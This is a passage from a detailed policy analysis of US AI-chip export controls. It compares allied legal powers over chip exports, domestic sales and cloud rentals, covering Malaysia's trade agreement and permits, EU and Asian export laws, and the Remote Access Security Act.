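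The agreement also gives Malaysia little protection on tariffs. Article 7.4 lets either side impose additional tariffs for reasons such as economic or national security. If one side thinks the other has broken a promise, it can act under its own law, after consultations "when practicable". There is no tribunal, and either side can terminate the agreement with 180 days' notice.

In Malaysia the agreement set off a dispute about sovereignty. The opposition politician Azmin Ali, a former trade minister, called Article 5.1 the "most damaging clause" because it would force Malaysia to take Washington's side, according to The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed 'act of surrender' amid sovereignty concerns*. The trade minister at the time, Zafrul Aziz, answered that Malaysia had to act only on problems it shared with the United States. *ART Sovereignty and Due Process* (2025),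 published by his ministry, MITI, states that Articles 5.1 and 5.2 are "explicitly anchored in Malaysia's domestic laws" and apply only where the two countries share economic or national security concerns.

The ministry's reading fits Article 5.1, which mentions a shared concern, better than Article 5.2. The duty in Article 5.2(1) does not depend on a shared concern. It refers to Malaysia's "domestic regulatory process", but that phrase most naturally describes how Malaysia is to carry out the duty. The ministry's reading still matters in practice because Malaysian officials would write the rules.

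The agreement takes effect 60 days after both governments certify that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they choose another date. It was still unratified in June 2026, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026), and there is no sign that it has taken effect since. Article 5.2 is therefore probably not yet binding, though Washington already acts as if it can measure Malaysia's compliance and punish breaches.

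The tariff terms have also changed. Malaysia had accepted a tariff of 19 percent. On 24 July 2026 the United States imposed tariffs of 10 to 12.5 percent on 60 economies over forced labor, including 10 percent on Malaysia, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia to continue engagement with US over forced labor tariffs, says PM* (2026). In November the US Trade Representative proposed up to 18 percent more. It was also considering rates of up to 25 percent if it found Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026). Johari Abdul Ghani, now the trade minister, said he would negotiate to keep the total at or below 19 percent. The final rates are due in the first quarter of 2027.

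Malaysia signed an agreement promising to align with every American export control, but 13 months later it was on BIS's list of diversion risks and faced possible new tariffs. Malaysia had not ratified the agreement, and BIS may have had good evidence that chips were being diverted through the country. But other governments considering a similar clause will notice that signing it did not bring Malaysia easier access to chips.

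On 1 December 2026, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies that invest in Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said it would not agree to conditions that kept Chinese or other companies from investing there and producing chips for their own markets. He described the American condition as a requirement that chips American companies make in Malaysia go only to the United States. Nothing in BIS's summary of the November rule matches that description, so he may have been referring to a term still under negotiation. Either way, his position is hard to reconcile with a promise to align with *all* American controls, because the headquarters test and section 744.24 both depend on whether a company is Chinese.

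Malaysia may also lack the means to comply. It already requires a permit for exports of American AI chips, but Johari told parliament that officials did not have proper records of who was buying them. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that Malaysia has asked the United States for the names of companies that import advanced Nvidia chips. American suppliers and BIS probably hold much of this information. If the United States wants Malaysia to enforce a control on customers, sharing this information may help more than adding another clause to a trade agreement.

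### Other trade deals and the Gulf chip agreements

Wealthier allies have made softer promises. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to work with the United States to adopt technology security requirements "in line with those of the United States". The United States said it would try to facilitate the chip exports once those requirements were in place. This is closer to a direct exchange of controls for chips than anything in the Malaysian agreement, but the commitments are worded as "intends", "plans" and "endeavor", and neither side could enforce them. Britain's trade deal of May 2025, which both governments described as not legally binding, also mentions cooperation on export controls. Cambodia, which has far less bargaining power, signed an agreement on the same day as Malaysia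 with similar language on aligning with American controls.

The Gulf states could instead offer money and electricity for very large data centers. When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the White House announced that the United Arab Emirates would further align its national security regulations with US regulations, with strong protections against the diversion of American technology. The Emirates also promised to invest in American data centers at least as large as those they built at home. Neither government appears to have published the full agreement, so it is unclear which terms are binding or whether "align" requires a new Emirati law.

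The licences contain more concrete terms. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met strict security and reporting requirements. At about 60,000 TPP per chip, each approval covered up to about 2.1 billion TPP, more than two and a half times the basic cap that the AI Diffusion Rule would have set for a middle-tier country.

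This approach lets BIS check how one company behaves before approving the next shipment, without having to judge a whole country's legal system. Several Gulf states remain in country groups for which advanced chips need a licence, so BIS can credibly threaten to stop supply. But a licence condition binds only the company that accepts it. It does not give the Emirati or Saudi authorities a law to enforce against other companies, and it would not apply to a data center that used chips from another source.

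### Which offers changed what governments did

| Offer | What a government had to do | What its companies gained | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia exemption, 2022 | Commit to substantially similar controls | Freedom from US licences for many locally made goods | 37 governments took part |
| IEC licence exception, September 2024 | Control the same item | Easier trade with the United States and other partners | It mostly rewarded existing controls |
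| Equipment exclusions, December 2024 | Win a place on BIS's list | Licensing by their own government for sales to China | Japan and the Netherlands kept their own systems |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | For a higher cap, sign an arrangement with Washington | More chips | BIS never enforced the rule |
| Malaysian trade agreement, October 2025 | Align with all US controls | Possible favourable treatment | Malaysia had not ratified it by June 2026 |
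| Gulf chip agreements, 2025 | Promise closer alignment | Very large chip purchases | BIS set security terms for individual companies |

The Russia exemption drew the most governments, in large part because of the war. Its design also helped, because the benefit was specific, took effect as soon as BIS listed a country, and went to governments that badly wanted to keep control over their own exporters. Malaysia's agreement has almost the opposite design, with a broad promise and a reward left to American discretion.

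An exemption also has to relieve a real burden on companies. For most of 2022 to 2026, a Japanese or German data center could rent computing power to Chinese customers without BIS's permission, so Washington had no requirement to waive. Under Section 744.24, an operator near Osaka may now need US permission to serve a customer in Japan, which gives the Japanese government a reason to want to regain control of that decision.

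In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes exclusions for recommender systems and, in the five-country requirement, for American companies, but none for countries that adopt a similar control. It could add one under its power to create licence exceptions. If it followed the 2022 model, BIS would list countries whose own law requires a permit before a data center supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, and operators there would apply to their own government instead of BIS.

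American officials would have reason to hesitate, because BIS would be giving up case-by-case review and another government might approve customers that BIS would have refused. BIS could limit that risk with a partial exemption, for example by letting the ally decide on customers up to a higher TPP threshold while BIS continued to review those using the largest clusters. BIS would also have to judge whether an ally with a suitable law was questioning its data centers properly. Few governments could qualify immediately, because they would first need legal authority over computing services in which no chip crosses a border.

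## Allied legal powers over AI chip exports and end uses

Most US allies could lawfully require a licence to export AI chips. Few could apply an end-use control to an ordinary company on the basis of its Chinese ownership. None seems able to use its export control law to restrict a sale to such a company when the buyer and seller are in the same country.

Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, compared American export control powers with those of the EU, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan for CSIS, a Washington think tank. They found the allies' powers "significantly less comprehensive", but concluded that allies already had most or all of the authority they would need to tighten controls on advanced AI technology. That conclusion holds up fairly well for chips that cross a border, but much less well for chips that stay in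 the country.

Allied officials told Allen and Goldston that after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, they used existing laws to impose restrictions that they had thought would require new legislation. A ministry that says it lacks a legal power may therefore have that power but not yet have wanted to use it.

### The EU's dual-use regulation

Regulation 2021/821 applies directly in all 27 EU member states. The European Commission updates Annex I, the common list of items that need a licence to leave the EU, while national authorities decide licence applications, inspect exporters and prosecute offenders. As under Wassenaar, a government can require a licence and still approve every application.

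The Commission said it lacked the legal power to adopt uniform controls across the EU. In November 2025, it added items blocked by Russia to Annex I with member states' support. These items included some advanced computing chips, such as programmable logic devices. The Commission would probably need similar agreement among members to copy the American thresholds for AI chips.

Article 4 of the regulation is the main catch-all control. It requires a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities inform the exporter that the item may be intended for one of three uses:

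- weapons of mass destruction;
- military use in a country under an arms embargo;
- parts for military goods that someone exported without permission.

An exporter who already knows of such a use must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. Training a commercial chatbot for a Hangzhou company is not one of the three uses.

Article 4 may not cover the Chinese army. The regulation counts only arms embargoes imposed by the Council of the EU, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or the UN Security Council. The 1989 European arms embargo on China was a political declaration by heads of government, which does not clearly qualify.

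Article 5 of the EU dual-use regulation extends controls beyond weapons to unlisted surveillance tools. Hughes Hubbard's *The new EU dual-use regulation enters into force*, a law firm's guide, explains that national authorities can require a licence if such tools may help someone commit serious human rights violations. But the regulation defines these tools as specially designed for covert surveillance, so they don't include general-purpose AI servers.

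Articles 9 and 10 give member states more discretion. Article 9 lets a member state restrict exports of an unlisted item for reasons of public security or human rights. The Commission publishes these national lists and released its first compilation in October 2023. Article 10 then lets other member states require a licence for the same item if they inform the exporter that it may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights.

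If the Netherlands put AI servers on its national control list, Germany could tell a Munich exporter that it needed a licence for a particular shipment to Shanghai, even if Germany had never listed the servers itself. This is the closest EU law comes to an end-use control on AI chips that does not depend on weapons. Officials would have to identify the shipment and inform the exporter, whereas the US headquarters test requires the seller to check.

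The Court of Justice of the EU has interpreted "public security" broadly. In a 1995 case about a furnace that the German company Fritz Werner wanted to sell to Libya, the court held that public security includes external security, and that a serious disturbance to a country's foreign relations could affect it. A government could reasonably argue that large AI clusters in China meet that test. It would have to defend the argument in court if an exporter sued, whereas ECRA shields most BIS decisions from ordinary court review.

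### The Netherlands and Germany

The Dutch Strategic Goods Decree implements Annex I and Article 9, and the government used Article 9 in 2023 to control some chipmaking equipment. Dutch rules do not mention China. According to the trade minister at the time, officials consider the end user and the destination when they decide each application. The Netherlands can therefore treat Chinese buyers more strictly without writing a rule about them, as long as the item is listed and is leaving the country.

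Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Act lets the government restrict exports to protect essential security interests, public order or foreign relations. When Allen and Goldston wrote, Germany's national list contained 20 dual-use items that no multilateral regime controlled. German officials told them that these controls applied in principle to all countries, although EU members and other allies were effectively exempt. The officials said Germany would have to use sanctions to target one country, and EU sanctions need the agreement of all 27 governments.

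Section 6 of the German act also lets the government stop a single foreign transaction that endangers one of these interests. The order lapses after six months unless the government turns it into a regulation. Germany could use this power to block one worrying shipment of servers, but it would be poorly suited to a standing control on Chinese customers.

Neither country has an equivalent of the US Entity List. They can blacklist a Chinese company only through sanctions.

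### Britain

The Export Control Act 2002 lets British ministers control exports, technology transfers, technical assistance and some trade between other countries. They have used the act to list quantum computers without waiting for a multilateral regime, and they could do the same for AI chips.

When Britain left the EU, it kept the catch-all control in an older EU law, *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009). This control lets the Secretary of State inform an exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence because it may be intended for weapons of mass destruction. The government's notice to exporters *NTE 2021/12* (2021) explains that Northern Ireland instead follows the EU's 2021 regulation. A company in Belfast may face different rules from one in London for the same server.

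In May 2022 Britain added China to the destinations covered by its military end-use control and extended that control to police and security services. British officials can therefore stop an unlisted AI server from going to a Chinese police force more easily than most EU governments can. They still have no general power to stop the server from going to an ordinary Chinese company.

### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

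Japan controls goods under Article 48 of its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act and technology under Article 25. Article 48 refers to exports of specified goods to specified regions, so the cabinet could apparently make an AI chip control specific to China. Japanese ministers have said that their chip equipment controls do not target any one country.

In October 2025 Japan extended its catch-all controls. Until then, exporters had to check for conventional weapons uses mainly when they sold to countries under UN arms embargoes. They now must also check when they sell certain sensitive goods to most other countries, including China. The trade ministry, METI, can also require a licence for a shipment to a trusted partner if it suspects diversion. These changes go further than the law Allen and Goldston described, but they still concern weapons.

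Japan's METI publishes a list of foreign companies and institutions that may be involved in weapons programmes, and added 42 names in January 2025. Exporters are expected to take particular care when dealing with a listed entity, and often need a licence. METI can list companies only on narrower grounds than BIS can for its Entity List, so it could not easily add a company just because it trains large AI models.

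South Korea long had less freedom to list items than Japan. Its Foreign Trade Act allowed the government to control goods in line with international regimes. An amendment in August 2024 added "the equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", which could cover an informal deal among a few governments. South Korea had not yet used this power for advanced chips when Allen and Goldston wrote.

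The amendment gives a plurilateral agreement a legal importance in South Korea that it does not have in Japan. If the United States simply asked Seoul to copy an American rule, exporters could question whether that was "multilateral" cooperation. The South Korean government would have a stronger argument that it was if Japan and the Netherlands adopted the same control.

South Korea's catch-all control covers unlisted goods for use in weapons of mass destruction and, since 2020, conventional weapons. The government has used it more broadly, restricting more than a thousand kinds of otherwise unlisted goods going to Russia and Belarus, many of them ordinary industrial products. South Korea also has a denial list based on UN sanctions.

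Taiwan's law allows more direct action against China. Its export control list copies the EU's, but Taiwan also has separate lists for Russia and Belarus, North Korea and Iran, and it restricts exports of 12 categories of chipmaking equipment to China. In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to its list of restricted companies. Three months earlier, Allen and Goldston had written that no ally had publicly blacklisted Chinese AI or chip companies. Taiwan's catch-all control, however, applies only if there is a risk that an item will contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

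### Singapore

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers exports, transhipment, transit and brokering. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025) describes the act as aligned with the main multilateral regimes and says that Singapore has no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral controls.

Singapore draws up its own list of strategic goods, so it could probably add AI chips without the agreement of an export control regime. It has acted outside UN sanctions before, stopping exports to Russia of military goods and certain electronics and computers in March 2022. But its catch-all control, like Malaysia's, is aimed at weapons of mass destruction.

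Adding AI chips to Singapore's export control list would also miss much of the trade that worries US officials. In February 2025 Singapore's trade ministry said that physical deliveries to the country made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Most of the sales that Nvidia billed to companies in Singapore involved goods that never entered the country. Singapore's brokering rules could cover some of these sales, but only if it first listed the chips.

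Singapore has instead relied on general criminal law. Export Compliance Daily's *Singapore warns companies about using it to circumvent other nations chip export* (2025) reports that Singapore charged three men with fraud over alleged illegal exports of Nvidia chips. A few weeks later, Singapore Customs' *Joint Advisory* (2025) warned traders about other countries' unilateral chip controls. Fraud law may cover a buyer who lies to a supplier about where servers are going, even if Singapore does not control the servers, but it does not cover a buyer who tells the truth or is never asked.

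### Malaysia's permit for AI chips

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, announced that all exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance American AI chips now needed a permit. In its statement, *Export, transshipment and transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin* (2025), the ministry said the measure would "close regulatory gaps" while Malaysia considered adding the chips to its list of strategic items.

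The legal basis is narrower than the announcement. MITI relied on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all for unlisted items. Anyone who knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that such an item will be used for a "restricted activity" must notify the authorities at least 30 days before it leaves. The act defines restricted activities as supporting weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or dealing with people who do.

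*Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Rahmat Lim, concludes that on a plain reading, an exporter who does not suspect such a use does not have to notify anyone. On that reading, an exporter could send a thousand B200s from Johor to a Chinese chatbot company without a permit. The firm adds that MITI might demand notification anyway. It also notes that the directive covers advanced chips from any country, although MITI's announcement mentioned only American ones.

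Where MITI does require a permit, the application must include a re-export licence from the chips' country of origin, according to *MITI directive on export, transshipment and transit of advanced artificial intelligence chips*, a Malaysian legal briefing. For Nvidia chips, that presumably means a licence from BIS. This lets Malaysia match American decisions at its border without assessing Chinese customers itself, but only if exporters apply for permits. It is unclear what happens to a shipment for which BIS requires no licence.

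Malaysia could strengthen the system by listing the chips, so that exporters would need a permit whatever the chips were for. But in July 2026 Malaysia told the World Trade Organization that it still treated them as "unlisted strategic goods", according to the WTO database entry *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026). Malaysia had proposed amendments to the act for 2026.

Malaysia has a company blacklist, the order on restricted and prohibited end users in MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations*. Because the act is about weapons, the order would be poorly suited to listing ordinary AI companies.

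### What the laws allow

The table compares governments' powers under their export control laws with the powers they would need to match US end-use controls. "WMD" stands for weapons of mass destruction.

| Government | Listing AI chips without a regime's agreement | Catch-all beyond WMD and arms embargoes | Control of nationals' services abroad | Company blacklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | With broad support from members | Surveillance tools | WMD and some military uses | Sanctions only |
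| Netherlands | Yes | Items on another member's national list | Same as EU | Sanctions only |
| Germany | Yes | Same as Netherlands, plus orders against single transactions | Same as EU | Sanctions only |
| Britain | Yes | No, but treats China as an embargoed destination | Mainly weapons uses | Sanctions only |
| Japan | Yes | Conventional weapons, for certain goods | WMD | Weapons concerns |
| South Korea | Probably, with partners | Conventional weapons | WMD | Based on UN sanctions |
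| Taiwan | Yes | No | Under other security laws | Includes Huawei and SMIC |
| Singapore | Probably | No | Some brokering | UN sanctions |
| Malaysia | Probably | No | Some brokering | Weapons concerns |

None of these governments has a general power over reexports like that of the United States. Germany can require an Emirati buyer to promise not to resell a server to China. If the buyer breaks the promise, Germany can refuse to license further exports to it, but the resale in Abu Dhabi is not normally an offence under German law.

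In 2019, Japan began requiring individual licences to export hydrogen fluoride and some other chemicals to South Korea. Allen and Goldston cite a World Bank analysis which found that Japanese companies moved production of the chemicals to their South Korean subsidiaries. The companies did not need Japanese licences for this new supply because it was not exported from Japan.

For AI chips, American reexport rules currently cover most of this gap. The gap would matter more if BIS exempted countries with similar controls, as it did in its Russia rules. BIS could exempt shipments from Germany but still apply its own rules to later resales. If it exempted both, there might be no government with authority over the server once it reached Abu Dhabi.

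Allied controls on services are also narrow. A German engineer who repairs AI servers for a Chinese-owned data center in Johor would need a German licence only if the work supported one of the weapons or military uses specified in EU law. The United States had a similar limit until October 2022, when BIS decided that helping China make advanced chips could amount to supporting weapons of mass destruction. Allies could reinterpret their own laws in the same way, as Allen and Goldston recommend for chip manufacturing. That reasoning would be harder to apply to someone who maintains servers for an online shop.

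Some governments control their nationals' work through other laws. South Korea requires companies to get approval before exporting any of 76 national core technologies, and Taiwan restricts travel to China by people who work on sensitive technology. These laws can miss people who work remotely from their own country. A Taiwanese research institute found that engineers in Taiwan had worked remotely for the Chinese company Bitmain to help design AI chips.

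### A sale inside the country

Suppose a reseller sells 50 servers, each with eight B200s, to the local subsidiary of the Hangzhou company. The subsidiary will use them in the same country to train a chatbot. If that country is not the United States, the reseller needs a US licence because the headquarters test treats the subsidiary as Chinese. To see whether an ally could require its own licence, assume that it has already added the chips to its export control list.

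The reseller does not need a German licence to supply the servers to the subsidiary in Frankfurt. Regulation 2021/821 applies when goods leave the EU's customs territory, and these servers stay inside it. A company registered in Germany also counts as German under foreign trade law, whoever owns it. The subsidiary would need a licence to ship the servers to Hangzhou, but it generally would not need one to move them to Poland unless it knows that their final destination is outside the EU.

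Germany could not easily use Article 9 to restrict domestic sales, because it covers only exports. A new law restricting them would also have to respect the EU's rules on freedom of establishment, which protect companies formed in the EU even when foreigners own them. In *Xella* (2023), the Court of Justice rejected Hungary's reasons for blocking a foreign-owned EU group from buying a gravel producer. It held that a government relying on public security must show a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. Germany would have a much stronger security case for AI chips than Hungary had for gravel, but it would probably still need evidence of a threat beyond the buyer's nationality.

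The result is the same in Osaka, because Article 48 requires a licence to export goods, and selling servers to a company in the same city is not an export. Under Japanese law, a company with its main office in Japan is a resident, and so is the Japanese branch of a foreign company.

Japan controls some transfers within its borders. Since 2022, giving controlled technology to a resident under strong foreign influence, such as an employee of a foreign government, can require a licence. This rule applies to technology given to individuals, so it does not cover the sale of a server to a company.

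In Johor, the reseller does not need a permit because section 12 applies only when items leave Malaysia or pass through it. Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips either, so officials have no earlier chance to ask about the buyer. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that data centers do not have to tell the government who their end users are. Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some customer information, so it may know more about the subsidiary than the Malaysian government does.

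All three governments could prosecute a subsidiary that illegally sent the servers to China, and perhaps a reseller that knowingly helped. None has an equivalent of the headquarters test, so none could refuse the original sale under export control law just because of who owned the buyer.

The test, like section 744.24, does not apply within the United States, so a reseller in California can generally supply the Hangzhou company's American subsidiary without a licence if the servers stay in the country.

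Taiwan has a partial substitute in Article 13 of its Foreign Trade Act, which forbids companies to change the declared end use or end user of strategic goods without approval. If another ally adopted a similar rule for imported AI chips, a reseller would need permission before selling servers to anyone other than the declared user. The government would still have to decide which buyers to refuse, and chips already in the country might fall outside the rule.

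Governments can also intervene through laws unrelated to exports. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order under a 1952 law on the availability of goods to take control over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. It suspended the order in November. The law let the government intervene in one company during what it considered an emergency. Controlling routine server sales would need something closer to the permits that many countries require for buying explosives.

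### Staff, budgets and penalties

Few governments publish figures that allow a fair comparison of enforcement. The United States allocated $222.4 million to BIS in fiscal year 2024. Allen and Goldston put this at almost twice what Germany planned to allocate in 2025 to BAFA, the office that handles its export licences. The gap in export control funding is probably larger, because BAFA also runs energy and business subsidy programmes.

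BIS is short of resources too. Its licensing workload roughly doubled after 2012, while its budget for the work stayed fairly flat after adjusting for inflation. In 2024 the head of BIS told Congress that staff relied on computer systems from 2006 and 2008. An ally with fewer officials would struggle to trace the owners of every data center customer.

Most countries divide export control work among several agencies. Japan's METI has separate offices for policy, licensing and inspection, and a nongovernmental centre helps companies comply. In South Korea, a specialist institute supports the ministries. In Singapore, Customs and the police are the main enforcement agencies, according to Reed Smith's *Singapore targets businesses and individuals violating or circumventing other countries’ export controls*. These arrangements do not show how many people are available to investigate AI chips.

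Malaysia has a particularly large task. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the country had 117 approved data center projects in November 2026 and planned to notify all of them once Washington formally communicated its new requirements. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the trade minister said operators should comply with those requirements. The minister's statement helps the United States, but it does not make breaking American rules an offence in Malaysia.

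Alhadjri and Zain (2026) report in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* that Malaysia is also checking whether anyone illegally re-exported chips. Because the review is under Malaysian law, investigators may have to decide whether section 12 covers shipments with no link to weapons.

If it does, the penalties are substantial for individuals but modest for large companies. A person who deliberately breaks section 12 faces up to ten years in prison. A company faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit, or about $5 million, which is probably less than a quarter of the value of the 50 servers in the example. American penalties can also be small. In 2024 BIS fined the chipmaker GlobalFoundries $500,000, about 3 percent of the value of the shipments it had made to a company on the Entity List.

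Investigators in Southeast Asia also depend on information held in the United States. Singapore was already investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had broken its laws when BIS moved on 23 November 2026 to put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List over the risk that they would divert advanced computing technology. The next day Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that Singapore had asked the United States for information and that "not all of it was forthcoming" (Wong Pei Ting, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).

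The prime minister also said that Singapore would not enforce American export controls itself, but was working on a mechanism to let the United States enforce them. Singapore could cooperate in this way without adopting a headquarters test. He did not say whether American officials would be able to inspect data centers or question their customers.

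## Allied legal powers over cloud access to AI chips

When a Chinese company rents AI chips in Osaka, the operator keeps the chips and the customer uses them over the internet. No goods cross a border, so most allied export control law does not apply. US law had the same gap until BIS recently closed part of it by regulating the chips rather than the rental. An ally that wanted to match section 744.24 would first have to choose whether to regulate the chips or the rental.

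### What a cloud customer receives

Export control laws generally cover goods, software and technology, where "technology" means the information needed to develop, produce or use controlled goods. A company that buys a server receives goods, while one that rents a server sends it data and programs and gets back results. If the company is training an AI model, the main result is the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned.

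The weights do cross a border when the customer downloads them. The AI Diffusion Rule added certain weights to the US control list as entry 4E091. Allen and Goldston note that it also extended the foreign direct product rule to weights, so it could have covered a model trained in Osaka on American chips. BIS never enforced the rule, and Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed the entry in November 2026. Allied control lists do not appear to have an equivalent. A Hangzhou company can therefore usually download a finished commercial model without anyone's permission, which leaves training as the only stage to control.

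### How BIS has treated remote access since 2009

In opinions issued in 2009 and 2014, BIS left cloud computing capacity outside the EAR. It treated hosted software the same way. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS did not consider it an export when a foreign customer ran a program on an American server, provided that the customer could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

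BIS began to narrow this position on 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In a policy statement, BIS (2025) said it was updating its earlier opinions because access to advanced chips for training AI models could help China and other arms-embargoed countries with military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. From then on, a supplier might need a licence to send chips to a foreign cloud company that would train models for Chinese customers. A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded* explains that this applied only if the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that a model would serve one of those uses. A supplier would rarely know that about a commercial chatbot.

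BIS also warned in the statement that it might add foreign companies to the Entity List for supporting such training, regardless of what they knew and even if they had broken no rule. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) points out that BIS could do this even if a company's work had no other connection to the EAR. BIS therefore had leverage over foreign cloud companies before it had any rule about their services.

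In January 2026, BIS issued a rule setting out its new policy on chip sales to China. The rule requires licence applicants to list remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The buyer must also screen its customers. These conditions apply only to companies seeking a licence. In January 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a general duty for American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs. It based the proposal on emergency powers rather than ECRA, and had not completed it when the administration changed a year later.

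### Why BIS regulated the chips

BIS said in November 2026 that it aimed to align the protections for remote access with its controls on physical shipments. It could have done that more directly by requiring a licence to rent out the chips. It most likely did not because ECRA gives it power only over items and a few named activities of US persons, which do not include a rental by a Japanese company. Members of Congress had also been saying that BIS lacked the power to license the service, and a cloud company could have quoted those members in court if BIS had tried.

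Regulating the chips also gives BIS leverage over foreign operators. BIS claims authority over nearly every advanced chip through the foreign direct product rule, though it has no obvious authority over a contract between a Japanese operator and a Chinese customer. An operator that expects to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips has a strong reason to comply. That reason would weaken if good chips became available from China.

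### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, a bill before Congress, would let BIS regulate cloud access to AI chips. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). Mike Lawler, the bill's sponsor, told the House that physical export controls did not apply to remote access, and his colleague Bill Huizenga argued, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." The House had passed an earlier version in 2024.

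The *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026) defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction, over a network, from somewhere other than where the item is. The definition applies only if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. One supporter, Michael Baumgartner, said in the debate that it covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The text names no countries, so BIS could also use it against a customer in Dubai or Berlin.

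The bill would change two things that matter to allies. First, a chip in Virginia is under US jurisdiction, so BIS could require a licence before an American cloud company rented it to someone in Hangzhou. That would close the domestic gap in section 744.24. (The Hangzhou company's American subsidiary might still escape, because a company formed under US law is generally not a "foreign person".)

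Second, the bill would expand the President's duty to seek allied cooperation. That duty covers any controls the President imposes under section 4812(a), and the bill adds remote access to that subsection and directs the President to regulate it. If BIS used the new power, the President would have to ask allies to control the cloud service as well as the supply of chips. The drafters do not seem to have given this much thought, since they require Commerce to keep two committees informed about the security risk, method and economic effects of any planned rule, but not about talks with other governments.

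The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, a page on a bill-tracking site, listed Senate passage as pending. In June, the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed the bill and its Senate companion in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and there is no sign that the Senate has passed either since.

The annual defense bill is probably the Remote Access Security Act's last chance to pass this year. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, the committee's chairman, signalled support on 3 December for adding a group of chip export bills to it. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, counts three bills. The main one is the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If the Remote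 Access Security Act does not pass in that package or separately before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### How much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad

No government seems to publish a total, so the evidence consists mainly of press reports about individual deals, most of them from 2025.

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Kuala Lumpur with 60 hard drives in their suitcases. The drives held 4.8 petabytes of data for training an AI model on about 300 rented Nvidia servers. Their company had rented the servers through a Malaysian subsidiary with three local directors and an offshore parent. In November 2025 the same newspaper reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought for a data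 center in Jakarta. A month later the Financial Times reported that Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, had secured much of the capacity of a site in Osaka with about 15,000 B200 chips. Tencent dealt with the Japanese operator, Datasection, through a third party.

The table converts these figures to total processing performance (TPP). The conversion for Malaysia assumes eight chips per server and 15,800 TPP per chip, the performance of a high-end chip of early 2025. The conversions for the other two use the B200's 36,000 TPP.

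| Customer | Location | Chips | Approximate TPP | Multiple of the US threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Chinese company | Malaysia | 2,400 | 38 million | 3 |
| INF Tech | Jakarta | 2,300 | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent (whole site) | Osaka | 15,000 | 540 million | 45 |

All three would be well above the 12,000,000 TPP at which section 744.24 now applies. But these are the deals reporters noticed, so they are probably larger than average. Nothing in the reports suggests that the rentals were illegal at the time, so Chinese companies had little reason to avoid attention by renting less.

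Alibaba and ByteDance were also training models in Southeast Asian data centers by late 2025, according to the Financial Times. BIS's concern about Megaspeed in Singapore was chip diversion, not rental, but a government that never inspects the data centers in its territory will struggle to distinguish the two.

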